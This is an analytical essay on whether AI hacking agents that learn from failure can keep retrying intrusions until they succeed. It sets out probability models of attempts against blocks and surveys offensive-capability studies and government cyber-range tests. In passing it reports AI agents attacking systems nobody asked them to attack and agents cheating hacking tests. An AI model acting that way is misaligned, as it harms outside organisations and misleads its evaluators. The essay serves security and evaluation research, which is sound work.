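# Can a learning program keep retrying intrusions until it succeeds or is blocked?

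## What is the concern, and what does it assume?

A learning attacker is a program that tries to get into a computer system without permission and whose earlier tries shape its later ones. The concern is that such a program, unlike a person, won't get tired and give up after repeated failures. If it also improves as it goes, it seems bound to get into any system eventually.

Suppose a program controls a mechanical arm and has to open a locked door. It turns the handle, but a bolt holds the door shut. The program records that the handle moves freely and the bolt does not, so on its next try it pushes at the bolt instead. That fails too, but the frame gives a little near the hinges, and the program starts there on the third try. Nobody has told it how to open this door. It has only needed to be able to try again and to use what it learned from the previous attempt.

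The picture leaves out that the frame may be solid steel, and that the owner may fit a new lock overnight or hear the noise and come downstairs. Whether the worry is sound depends largely on details like these, and examining them requires a few exact terms.

### The basic terms

An intrusion means getting into a computer system without permission. An intruder looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that can let an intruder in. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also includes weak security procedures in its definition of the term. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that removes one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

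An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An attempt is one complete try at an intrusion, from a fresh start to success, failure or a block. A block is any event that ends the attempts, such as a locked login, a patch, a closed account or an unplugged machine.

One attempt can contain thousands of separate actions, and the two are easy to confuse. Lorica's *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI and data, takes its title from an incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 17,600 were the agents' individual actions, and the number of complete attempts was much smaller.

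### Four grades of persistence

"Persistent" can describe four different behaviors in a program, and people tend to mix them up when they argue about tireless attackers.

The simplest form of retrying is repetition, in which the program starts again and carries nothing over. This is close to useless for an ordinary program, since the same input to an unchanged target gives the same result. But an AI model's output is partly random, so a hundred fresh starts at one task produce a hundred somewhat different runs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind, which empties the agent's memory before each new run. More runs give the agent more chances to succeed, though it is no better at the task on the hundredth run than on the first.

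The next kind of retrying is working through a fixed list. The standard example is a brute-force attack, which NCSC defines as trying every possible password or encryption key in turn until one works. Each failure rules out one item and brings the program closer to the end of the list, but it doesn't affect what the program tries next, because someone set the order beforehand. If the answer isn't on the list, the program will reach the end without finding it.

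An agent adjusts when the result of one step affects its choice of the next, as the program at the door did. It can adjust within a single run, by reading an error message and changing course, but what it worked out is lost when the run ends. It can also save notes and read them at the start of the next attempt. *EvoTest* (2025), a paper on agents that improve over repeated tries at one task, describes an earlier system, Reflexion, in which the agent reflects in words on a failed try and the reflection becomes part of its instructions for the next one. The underlying model doesn't change. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), putting examples in a model's instructions activates the right part of the knowledge already in its parameters, the numbers set by training. Notes probably work in much the same way, though they can also contain facts about a particular target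 that earlier training could not have supplied.

Retraining changes those parameters. The attacker collects records of past runs and trains the model on them. This takes more computing power than note-taking, requires something to practise on, and normally happens before an attack begins. When Wei and colleagues retrained a model on its own runs, they kept only the successful ones, which doesn't fit the popular picture of an attacker that grows stronger with every defeat.

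Which of these count as "learning" depends on the definition. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a much-cited report on AI and security, describes machine learning as developing systems that improve at a task over time through experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for agents that develop themselves. The changes must come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on how it behaves, and the agent must be able to explore or start learning on its own.

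Repetition fails any such test. So does working through a fixed list, even if the program records what it has tried, because experience never changes the method. Retraining on past runs clearly meets the requirement of lasting change, and so do saved notes if the agent uses them. Adjustment within one run is harder to classify because it draws on experience but does not outlast the run, and "adapting" is a better word for it. The distinction matters less if a run lasts for days, since a defender would then face a program whose earlier experience affects what it does days later.

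### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the worry is an argument. It runs:

1. Attempts are cheap.
2. Failures are informative: each one improves the next attempt.
3. There is a way in to be found.
4. The target does not change faster than the attacker learns.
5. Nothing stops the attacker first.

Therefore success is only a matter of time.

The assumption that retrying is cheap has the most obvious support. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that trained AI systems can commonly do a task faster or at less cost than a person, and can do it many more times if given more computing power or copied. Lorica advises companies to plan for attackers "who can afford to fail". Wei and colleagues acknowledge that running a capable agent for a long time still costs a significant amount of money, but answer that the proceeds can cover it, since ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files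 until the victim pays) alone moves over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers. So "cheap" has to mean cheap relative to what the attacker stands to gain, which will be true when the target is a bank but may well not be when it is a village library.

The premise about failures conflates knowing whether an attempt worked with knowing why it failed. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking provides an unusually good signal of success, because an intruder who obtains restricted data knows it at once. The signal is much less informative about why an attempt failed. In their set-up, it is positive when the agent solves the task and zero otherwise, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. To learn more, the agent has to interpret the record of the failed run correctly.

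Agents are not very good at working out why they failed, at least on ordinary tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stream of household, shopping, web and tool-use tasks that the same models had already failed three times. The agents could learn only from failed runs, and nobody told them which runs had failed. Their notes and revised procedures helped them complete some of the failed tasks on a second try but rarely made them better at new ones, even over a stream of 800 tasks. In a sample of these updates, the researchers found mistaken explanations of the failure in roughly a quarter to a half, depending on the model and the task. Telling the agents whether they had failed brought only limited gains on new tasks, while letting them learn from successful runs helped much more.

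This finding supports the concern about intrusion in one way and weakens it in another. An attacker who wants to get into one particular system doesn't need general skill. Correcting the last failure is enough, and the agents could sometimes do that, though some of their second attempts may have succeeded by luck. However, Zhao and colleagues reset each task to its initial state before the agent retried it, and a defended system may not be reset between attempts.

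Large organisations plausibly have a way in. Brundage and colleagues describe many important computer systems as sprawling, cobbled together from different parts and badly maintained, and even careful maintenance leaves zero-days unpatched. But the premise that a way in exists requires a flaw this particular attacker can reach. A program working remotely can't use a weakness that requires someone to be inside the building, however many times it tries.

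Whether the target changes depends on its type. Wei and colleagues separate stateful targets, which remember earlier attempts and may react to them, from non-stateful ones, which an attacker can reset or copy so that every attempt starts from the same point. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, while a program file on the attacker's own machine is non-stateful, so the attacker can keep failing there in private until the money runs out. Because of this difference, they assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at a stateful target and has to do all the improving beforehand on something else. Targets also change for reasons unrelated to any attack, such as scheduled patches.

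The last premise is often left unstated. Even if all the others are true, the attacker can still fail because an administrator closed an account on the second day. This premise is also in tension with the one that retrying takes few resources, since thousands of attempts may use almost no computing power but make the attacker much more likely to be noticed.

The phrase "only a matter of time" is less definite than it sounds, because it covers both an intrusion that would take ten hours and one that would take ten thousand years. The premises about the target and the block therefore only have to fail before the attacker gets in, not permanently.

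### Who has voiced the worry

Security agencies have long described human attackers in similar terms. They use the term "advanced persistent threat" for a well-resourced group that keeps attacking the same target. According to NIST, the US standards institute, such a group "pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period" and adapts to the defenders' efforts to resist it. NCSC says more bluntly that these groups "will persist until they are successful". Both definitions assume considerable skill and resources, and much of the worry about learning attackers is that persistent attacks will no longer require them.

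In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave an early public demonstration of automated hacking by holding a contest in which programs attacked one another's systems and defended their own. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes half a dozen racks of servers on a hotel stage, competing for ten hours for a $2 million prize, and reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier found the contest sobering. The winning program then did poorly against human experts.

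The 2018 report by Brundage and 25 co-authors grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. They expected attackers to use AI's ability "to learn from experience" to prepare attacks that existing defences and staff could not handle without further investment. They knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time, and they thought it unclear whether adaptable AI would favour attackers or defenders. In a survey they cite, however, 62% of respondents at the security conference Black Hat expected AI attacks within a year. On a University of Cambridge page about the report, Brundage said that, besides superhuman hacking, people should consider AI that is worse than a human at the job but "much more scalable than human labour".

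By 2025, Wei and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, had made the argument more specific. They held that hacking is especially open to self-improvement because success is easy to recognize, the financial incentives are strong, and attackers can in many cases reset the target. In their experiments, an agent's score on practice hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% for under $36 of computing. Their main complaint was that safety testing usually examines an agent as it stands and not as an attacker might improve it. They did not make the much stronger claim that every system falls in the end.

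Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents now hack "at computer speeds and scale" and that this threatened to shift the balance towards attackers unless AI-assisted defence improved. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation from the US National Academies, was more cautious, and expected effects on that balance that could be significant but would be difficult to measure.

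### A person's tool, or a program acting unasked

"AI attacker" can mean a program that a person directs at a chosen victim, or one that attacks something nobody asked it to attack. Brundage and colleagues wrote only about deliberate use by people and organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both, with cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

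Deliberate use is the more familiar case. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters". Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that most current AI systems can carry out attacks with minimal prompting, so people can launch attacks without having learned how, although skilled attackers still get better results.

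Whether a person is directing the program matters most for the premise that nothing stops the attacker. If the provider closes that person's account, they can open another, move the program to a different machine and restart it with its saved notes. So a block that stops the program may only delay the person. A program acting unasked would have to do these things itself, and it often runs on machines owned by the company that would want to switch it off. But no one has decided how much effort the target is worth, and no one is waiting to stop the program once it succeeds.

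In some real incidents, people asked a model to hack and it attacked systems they had not asked it to attack. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* looked at cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 and found none in which a model had decided on its own to attack random targets. Researchers were testing the models' hacking ability, and for that purpose had supplied lifelike tools, weak systems to attack or a connection to the internet. Even so, OpenAI's agent attacked public services outside the company during an internal test, and Meta's model breached another organisation's systems after a misconfiguration gave it access to the internet.

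## Does trying again and again make success certain?

Under one assumption, it very nearly does. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with chance 1 − p, two in a row fail with chance (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The attacker gets in unless all n attempts fail, so the chance of success within n attempts is:

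1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is just under 10% after a hundred attempts, 63% after a thousand and more than 99% after five thousand. It never reaches 100%, but with enough attempts the difference is too small to matter.

The worry about tireless attackers roughly follows this formula, with learning increasing p. But the result depends heavily on the starting value of p. If p is one in a billion, a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance of success, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed.

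### Hopeless targets and repeated mistakes

The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, is zero whenever the target has no flaw that the attacker can reach, and the attacker usually doesn't know whether there is one. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 0.1%. The overall chance of success then cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Each failure also makes it less likely that there is a way in. After a thousand failures, that probability has dropped from 50% to 27%, and after five thousand it is below 1%. A long run of failures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker is wearing the target down.

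Even where a flaw exists, a program can make the same mistake over and over. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that worms and other self-spreading programs already attack in huge numbers, but defences that stop one copy will typically stop them all, so extra identical attempts add little to the chance of success. AI agents vary their approach more than worms do, though less than the formula requires. Wei and colleagues saw their agents get stuck repeating the same command, and found that heavier retraining on past successes made a model's attempts more alike.

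Remembering a failed attempt can make a program more likely to repeat it. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave two fairly small models difficult theorems to prove and used a proof checker to mark the results. When one model was shown its own failed proof, it returned the same proof 61% of the time. When it was shown a failed proof of a different theorem, it repeated its own earlier proof less than 2% of the time. Over 64 attempts, that model succeeded in about 25% of runs if it carried forward its failed proofs and the checker's error messages, against 75% if it started fresh each time. The other model showed a smaller gap in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. Proving theorems is very different from breaking into a network, and Wei and colleagues got better results on hacking puzzles by rewriting the agent's instructions after each failure.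 Still, remembering past failures won't necessarily improve a program's chance of success.

### Why the average flattens out

Researchers usually report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. Because it is an average, pass@k depends on the mix of targets. Suppose that out of 100 targets, 40 are easy (a 20% chance of success per attempt), 40 are hard (a 1% chance) and 20 are impossible. Pass@k is then about 8% for one attempt, 40% for ten, 65% for a hundred and 80% for a thousand. The early gains come mostly from the easy targets and the later ones from the hard ones. More attempts can't raise the figure above 80% because the other 20 targets are impossible.

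In the best-known measurements of this kind, reported in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Every attempt started afresh, so the models could not learn from earlier ones. On a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250, the most allowed. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Across most tasks and models, the gains followed a smooth curve, which encouraged the idea that enough attempts could make up for a weak model. But all eight models in one family failed every problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, even after 10,000 attempts at each.

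*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later explained the curve. On any single problem, the chance of still having failed shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts, as the formula predicts, yet the average over many problems improves much more slowly. The paper attributes this to a small share of problems with tiny values of p. It also describes an exception, in which people tried to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Every request in the test got through within the permitted number of attempts, and the average climbed much faster. So when no target is very hard, retrying does succeed on all of them.

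Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying is also limited when the success signal sometimes accepts a wrong answer. In that case, more attempts can't correct the error, and a weak model may never match a single attempt by a strong one. This is less of an obstacle to intruders, who can usually tell whether they have got in.

Current models fail some tasks even after several attempts. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to find and repair flaws planted in real software, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The best model solved 67% of tasks with one attempt and 79% with four, and 20 tasks remained unsolved by any model. Those 20 are not necessarily impossible. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, gives the example of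 a task that an agent solves in one run out of ten on average, which has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. If the success rate stops rising with more attempts, that alone doesn't show whether a target is impossible or needs a hundred times as many attempts.

### The race between success and a block

So far the attacker has been free to continue for ever. Now let each attempt also carry a chance q of a block. The attacker gets another attempt only if this one neither succeeds nor brings on a block, which has chance (1 − p)(1 − q). The race therefore ends on any given attempt with chance 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which works out as p + q − pq. Success accounts for p of that, if an attempt that gets in and sets off a block at the same moment counts as a success. So the chance that success comes first is:

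p / (p + q − pq)

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of a block per attempt (q) | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

The attacker in the top row has the same p that gave a 63% chance of success over a thousand attempts, but its chance of making that many without a block is about one in 23,000. The race lasts 91 attempts on average. Learning that raises p tenfold gives the attacker even odds, but if the defender then raises q tenfold, the odds return to their original level.

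The formula does not depend on n, the number of attempts. When p and q are both small, the odds of success against a block are roughly p to q, so the outcome depends on how fast the attacker learns compared with how fast somebody stops it. Persistence guarantees success only if q is zero, as it may be when the attacker works on a private copy of some software. The formula then gives 100% for any p above zero. At the other extreme, when every attempt brings a block, it gives p, the chance of success from a single attempt. Wei and colleagues make this assumption about stateful targets, but most real targets probably fall somewhere between the two extremes.

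Real learning would be more gradual than a single tenfold jump. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt, while q stays at 1%. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked about 69% of the time, compared with 9% if it never improves. Learning that looks slow can therefore make a large difference, which is a good reason to take the worry seriously. But the improvement has to continue. If p levels off at 0.5%, the chance of success can't exceed 33%.

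These calculations apply to a single target. An attacker willing to accept any victim can spread its attempts over many targets, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that the total gain from all of them must then justify the total effort.

### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

The presentation *Five Lies & a Truth* words an old security saying as "Attackers only have to be right once; defenders have to be right every time". If nothing else mattered, a block would have to work every time and even a small p would be alarming.

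In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that even a modestly equipped attacker can break anything large and complex, provided it has enough different vulnerabilities. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours a year finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson calculated a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug after a year, but his figures actually give 1%, which strengthens his case. He also named ways to prevent this, such as a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, or a security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly.

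Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) distinguishes between layers of defence, which make each route to a target harder, and the number of routes, which gives the attacker more chances. If a route passes through three defences and each lets an attacker through 10% of the time, the route works 0.1% of the time. With a hundred such routes, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats the routes as independent, though in practice one stolen password may open several. It still shows why large organisations are harder to defend than a count of their defences would suggest.

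The saying is only about getting in, which is seldom an intruder's goal. Once in, the intruder typically has to find its way around the network, gain wider permissions, reach the data and copy it out. If there are five stages and each works 80% of the time, all five work only 33% of the time. Being able to try each stage twice without losing its place raises the intruder's chance to 82%. Being noticed is the bigger problem. With a 10% chance of discovery at each stage, the intruder has only a 59% chance of getting through all five unseen, even if everything it tries works.

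Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the saying, arguing that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding, and that the further the intrusion spreads, the more signs there are. He added that this works only if the defenders can see what is happening on their machines, which is often outside the security team's control. Defenders who start responding may also not finish in time.

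In one experiment, teams of AI agents gained entry to a machine far more often than they took full control of it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which each team defended one machine while attacking its opponent's identical one. Of the 46 teams, 28% gained entry and only one took full control. The matches lasted fifteen minutes and the model is well behind today's, so the rates themselves are out of date.

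An intruder who must avoid notice at every step needs consistency, which pass@k doesn't measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on business software tasks, twenty times each. One model succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but all twenty times on only 18%.

Lohn combines the stages, the learning and the race in one model. Each attacker faces a series of defences and keeps trying each one until it breaks. Broken defences stay broken unless somebody detects the attacker and repairs everything. His example has 15 defences, each of which takes 20 tries on average to break, and each try has a 5% chance of detection. He calculates that even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of a single breach is under 5%.

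That figure is too low because the calculation treats every attacker as needing the average number of tries. Among 100,000 attackers, some will be lucky and need far fewer. With p and q both at 5%, the race formula gives each attacker a 51% chance of breaking any one defence before a failed try leads to detection. The chance of breaking 15 in a row is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, we would expect four or five breaches, with a 99% chance of at least one.

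Lohn's broader conclusion, that a modest number of extra defences can offset an enormous number of attackers, still holds after the correction. Going from 15 defences to 22 brings the chance of any breach back under 5%, and 30 defences bring it down to about 0.02%. Both calculations assume that the defences fail independently. If 22 defences all accept the same administrator's password, one stolen password could defeat them all, so they work more like a single defence.

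## What do tests show about learning from failure and trying again?

A failed attempt is useful to an attacker who can tell that it failed, learn from it and try the same target again. Most tests of AI agents make all three easy. Under those conditions, the strongest models of late 2026 get through even the hardest mock network the UK government's testers have built. There is much less evidence about how agents perform when the target reacts to them.

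### What an agent can learn from a failure

The success signal is whatever shows the attacker that an attempt worked. Research papers call it a verifier. In hacking tests, the signal is often based on a "flag", a piece of text hidden where only a successful intruder should find it. A program checks whether the agent has submitted the right flag.

*More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports on agents that could spend more computation on tasks in several fields. The extra computation helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a set of health tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget, and AISI says that more computation helps little where feedback is weak.

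McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and let them submit more than one answer. The researchers told the model whether its last answer was right in some tests and left it to judge for itself in others. Further submissions generally raised scores, but the value of outside feedback varied across the sets of tasks. An agent may therefore gain from another try even when it isn't told whether the last one succeeded.

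The signal can also mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An agent can satisfy the checker in a way the testers did not intend, which counts as a success even though the agent has not shown the skill being tested. Defenders can mislead a real intruder similarly by setting up a decoy machine full of worthless files.

Whether an agent can use what it has learned depends on whether the target is stateful, meaning that earlier attempts can affect how it responds to later ones. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if it could reset the target each time. If the target blocked it after one failure, its chance would stay at 20%. Even if practice elsewhere raised that chance by half, it would be 30%, still far below 89%.

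The lessons lose value too. An agent may conclude from a failure that one service on a machine is secure and that it should look at another. That conclusion is useful until the owner rebuilds the machine, which makes the agent's notes out of date.

For many real targets, an attacker can often get hold of the software a company runs and fail against it in private, but cannot so easily copy the company's passwords, settings and staff. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target from outside, builds an imitation and trains an agent on it. How well this prepares the agent depends on how closely the imitation matches the target.

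### A 40% gain for $36

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues measured how much retrying helped an agent solve hacking puzzles. The agent used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 32 billion parameters. They took 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, dropped ten unsolvable ones, set aside 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. With one attempt at each, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles, or about 21 of 36.

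They then gave the attacker eight hours on a high-end AI chip, for under $36, and compared five ways of using that time. The agent could start again from scratch, work for longer within an attempt, rewrite its instructions after a failure, retrain on records of its own successes, or redesign the procedure it followed. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, which means a score of at least 81%, or about 29 puzzles.

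Rewriting the instructions after each failure helped most and needed little extra computation. Starting again and working for longer also brought large gains.

The 40% figure overstates how much the agent learned. The baseline allows one attempt per puzzle, whereas the improved score is a form of pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so some of the gain comes from repetition alone. A better measure of learning is the difference between retrying with rewritten instructions and simply retrying. Wei and colleagues found a difference, but it was smaller than the 40% figure.

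On these puzzles and two other sets, the researchers increased the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the length of an attempt from 10 rounds of action to 30. Both changes helped, but each further increase helped less. In the longer attempts, the agent often fell into the repetitive loops described earlier. The record of a long attempt could also be longer than the model could process at once.

The gains were much smaller when only the first attempt counted, as it would against a target that allows no second try. The agent could no longer start again or rewrite its instructions after failing, which were among the least resource-intensive ways to improve. Improvement had to come from preparation, which meant collecting practice puzzles, training on them and testing many versions of the agent. Wei and colleagues represented a stateful target only by scoring the first attempt, and the puzzles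 never reacted to what the agent did, so the results don't show how being noticed would affect an attacker.

The retraining did show that an agent can carry lessons from one task to another. After learning from just 33 successful runs at the practice puzzles, the model did better on test puzzles it had never seen. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that successful runs helped agents with new tasks much more than failures did.

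Neither study involved a serious intrusion, and the tasks were very different. Still, the results suggest that an agent learns mostly about the current target when it fails, and learns things it can use elsewhere when it succeeds. If so, an agent loses most of the benefit of failing when a target allows only one attempt.

The model was small even for 2025, and the puzzles were meant for teenagers, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current attackers can do. The test set was so small that each puzzle counted for almost three percentage points. The ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models, because some of the agent's weaknesses, especially its looping, were typical of its generation.

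### Three attempts at each of 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, used servers running real software instead of puzzles. Each of the 300 servers had one service with a publicly known vulnerability and either one or three others without one. The agents received the server's address and some standard security tools, and had to gain control of the machine without being told which software it ran or where the flaw was.

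The researchers tested 19 models and gave each three attempts per server. Each attempt ended after about 40 minutes or 40 steps. A model was counted as successful on a server if at least one attempt succeeded. The researchers rebuilt the server and restarted the agent between attempts, so the agent could not carry anything over.

Scores ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scoring highest. No model in the test was newer than December 2025. Three secure services instead of one made only a modest difference. The test contains only 30 different vulnerabilities, each on ten servers with different neighbouring services, so it is narrower than the number of servers suggests.

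We can't tell from the scores how often a single attempt worked. The best model's success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 23%, if it broke into each server it beat only once in three attempts, to 69.3%, if it broke into those servers every time. Luck certainly played some part. Two models scored slightly higher on the more crowded servers than on the simpler ones, but where they succeeded only on the crowded version, they did so in just one of three attempts.

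Some agents adjusted well within an attempt. One failed three times against a secure service, concluded that the service was probably not the weak point, and switched to the vulnerable one. It failed there three more times, changing its approach, and then got in. Other agents chose the wrong approach and kept altering its details until time ran out, or moved from one secure service to another.

Luo and colleagues attributed 42% of the failures to agents misusing their tools and 46% to shortcomings in the tools. Further attempts might correct some of the misuse, but they would not help an agent whose tools contained no exploit for the flaw, unless it could write its own. The server is a hopeless target for that agent, in the sense of the previous section, even though another attacker could break in easily.

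Three attempts are too few to measure consistency. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four older models 100 times each against a single machine with three deliberately weak services. The models fully succeeded in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs. Because the target was fixed and every run started fresh, the formula for repeated attempts applies almost exactly. The weakest model, at 25% per run, would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

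The model with 61 successes succeeded in every run it was able to finish. The other 39 were cut off because its provider ran short of capacity, not because of any defence on the target.

Memory may also have affected Erdem's results. One model could see the full record of its run, and in 57% of runs it tried a password found on one service against another. Two models that could see only their last five exchanges never did this. The remaining model had the same short memory but did it in 49% of runs, possibly because its runs were longer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from differences between the models. Erdem's software also told agents to move on when they repeated themselves, so the success rates include some outside help with loops.

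### When longer attempts began to pay

A limit of 40 steps may end an attempt that a capable agent could still have completed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the AI security company Irregular, examined how much such limits matter. According to the study, giving a model more computation on hacking tasks mostly added to the cost until late 2025. Many models lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from failures and soon stopped making progress, much like the agent that Wei and colleagues tested. But models released in November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount of computation.

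AISI measures computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens, so a 10-million-token limit would have made these tasks look impossible.

Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If that trend continued and each doubling added five points, going from 10% to 50% would take eight doublings, or 256 times as much computation. An attempt that cost $10 at the start would then cost $2,560. That is a lot to spend on a practice puzzle, but an attacker who expects to extort millions could easily afford it.

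Continuing an attempt eventually becomes wasteful. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this fell as the budget grew and then started to rise. AISI had expected the rise because, past a certain point, extra steps only prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal error or reached a dead end. An attacker would then do better to start again, which it can do freely only if the target keeps no state between attempts.

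In mid-2026 work, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. It measured the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

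Irregular let its agents take up to 1,000 turns in a single attempt, so an agent can fail, read the result and change course many times before the attempt ends. A first-attempt success rate from 2026 may therefore already reflect a great deal of learning from failure, all of it against a target that allowed the agent to continue.

### From single machines to whole networks

A cyber range is a mock computer network built for practice and testing. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover how an attacker would gain that access.

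AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version, including the first completion of a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through.

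| Range | Model | Attempts that finished the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
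| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, also solved the range in every completed run. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in the April tests of The Last Ones. It later reported that no model had finished that range with a limit below 30 million.

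Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the Zero Energy results, because twelve successes out of twelve imply a true rate of at least about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

An unfinished attempt can still complete many of the steps. The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts on The Last Ones. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. In a real company, an intruder who stopped there would not control the whole network but might already have reached something worth stealing.

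A single failure also matters less when a model has more attempts. On a test network that can be reset after each attempt, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the same model attacked a company once, there would be a 70% chance that the attempt would fail. If the company then rebuilt its network, the next attempt would be against a different target.

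Zero Energy is a poor example of an attacker succeeding through persistence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and then newer models succeeded every time. AISI does not describe any agent taking notes from one attempt to the next. The progress came from better models, which their developers had trained before the test began. Luo and colleagues similarly found that models with higher scores on general tests broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the more crowded ones.

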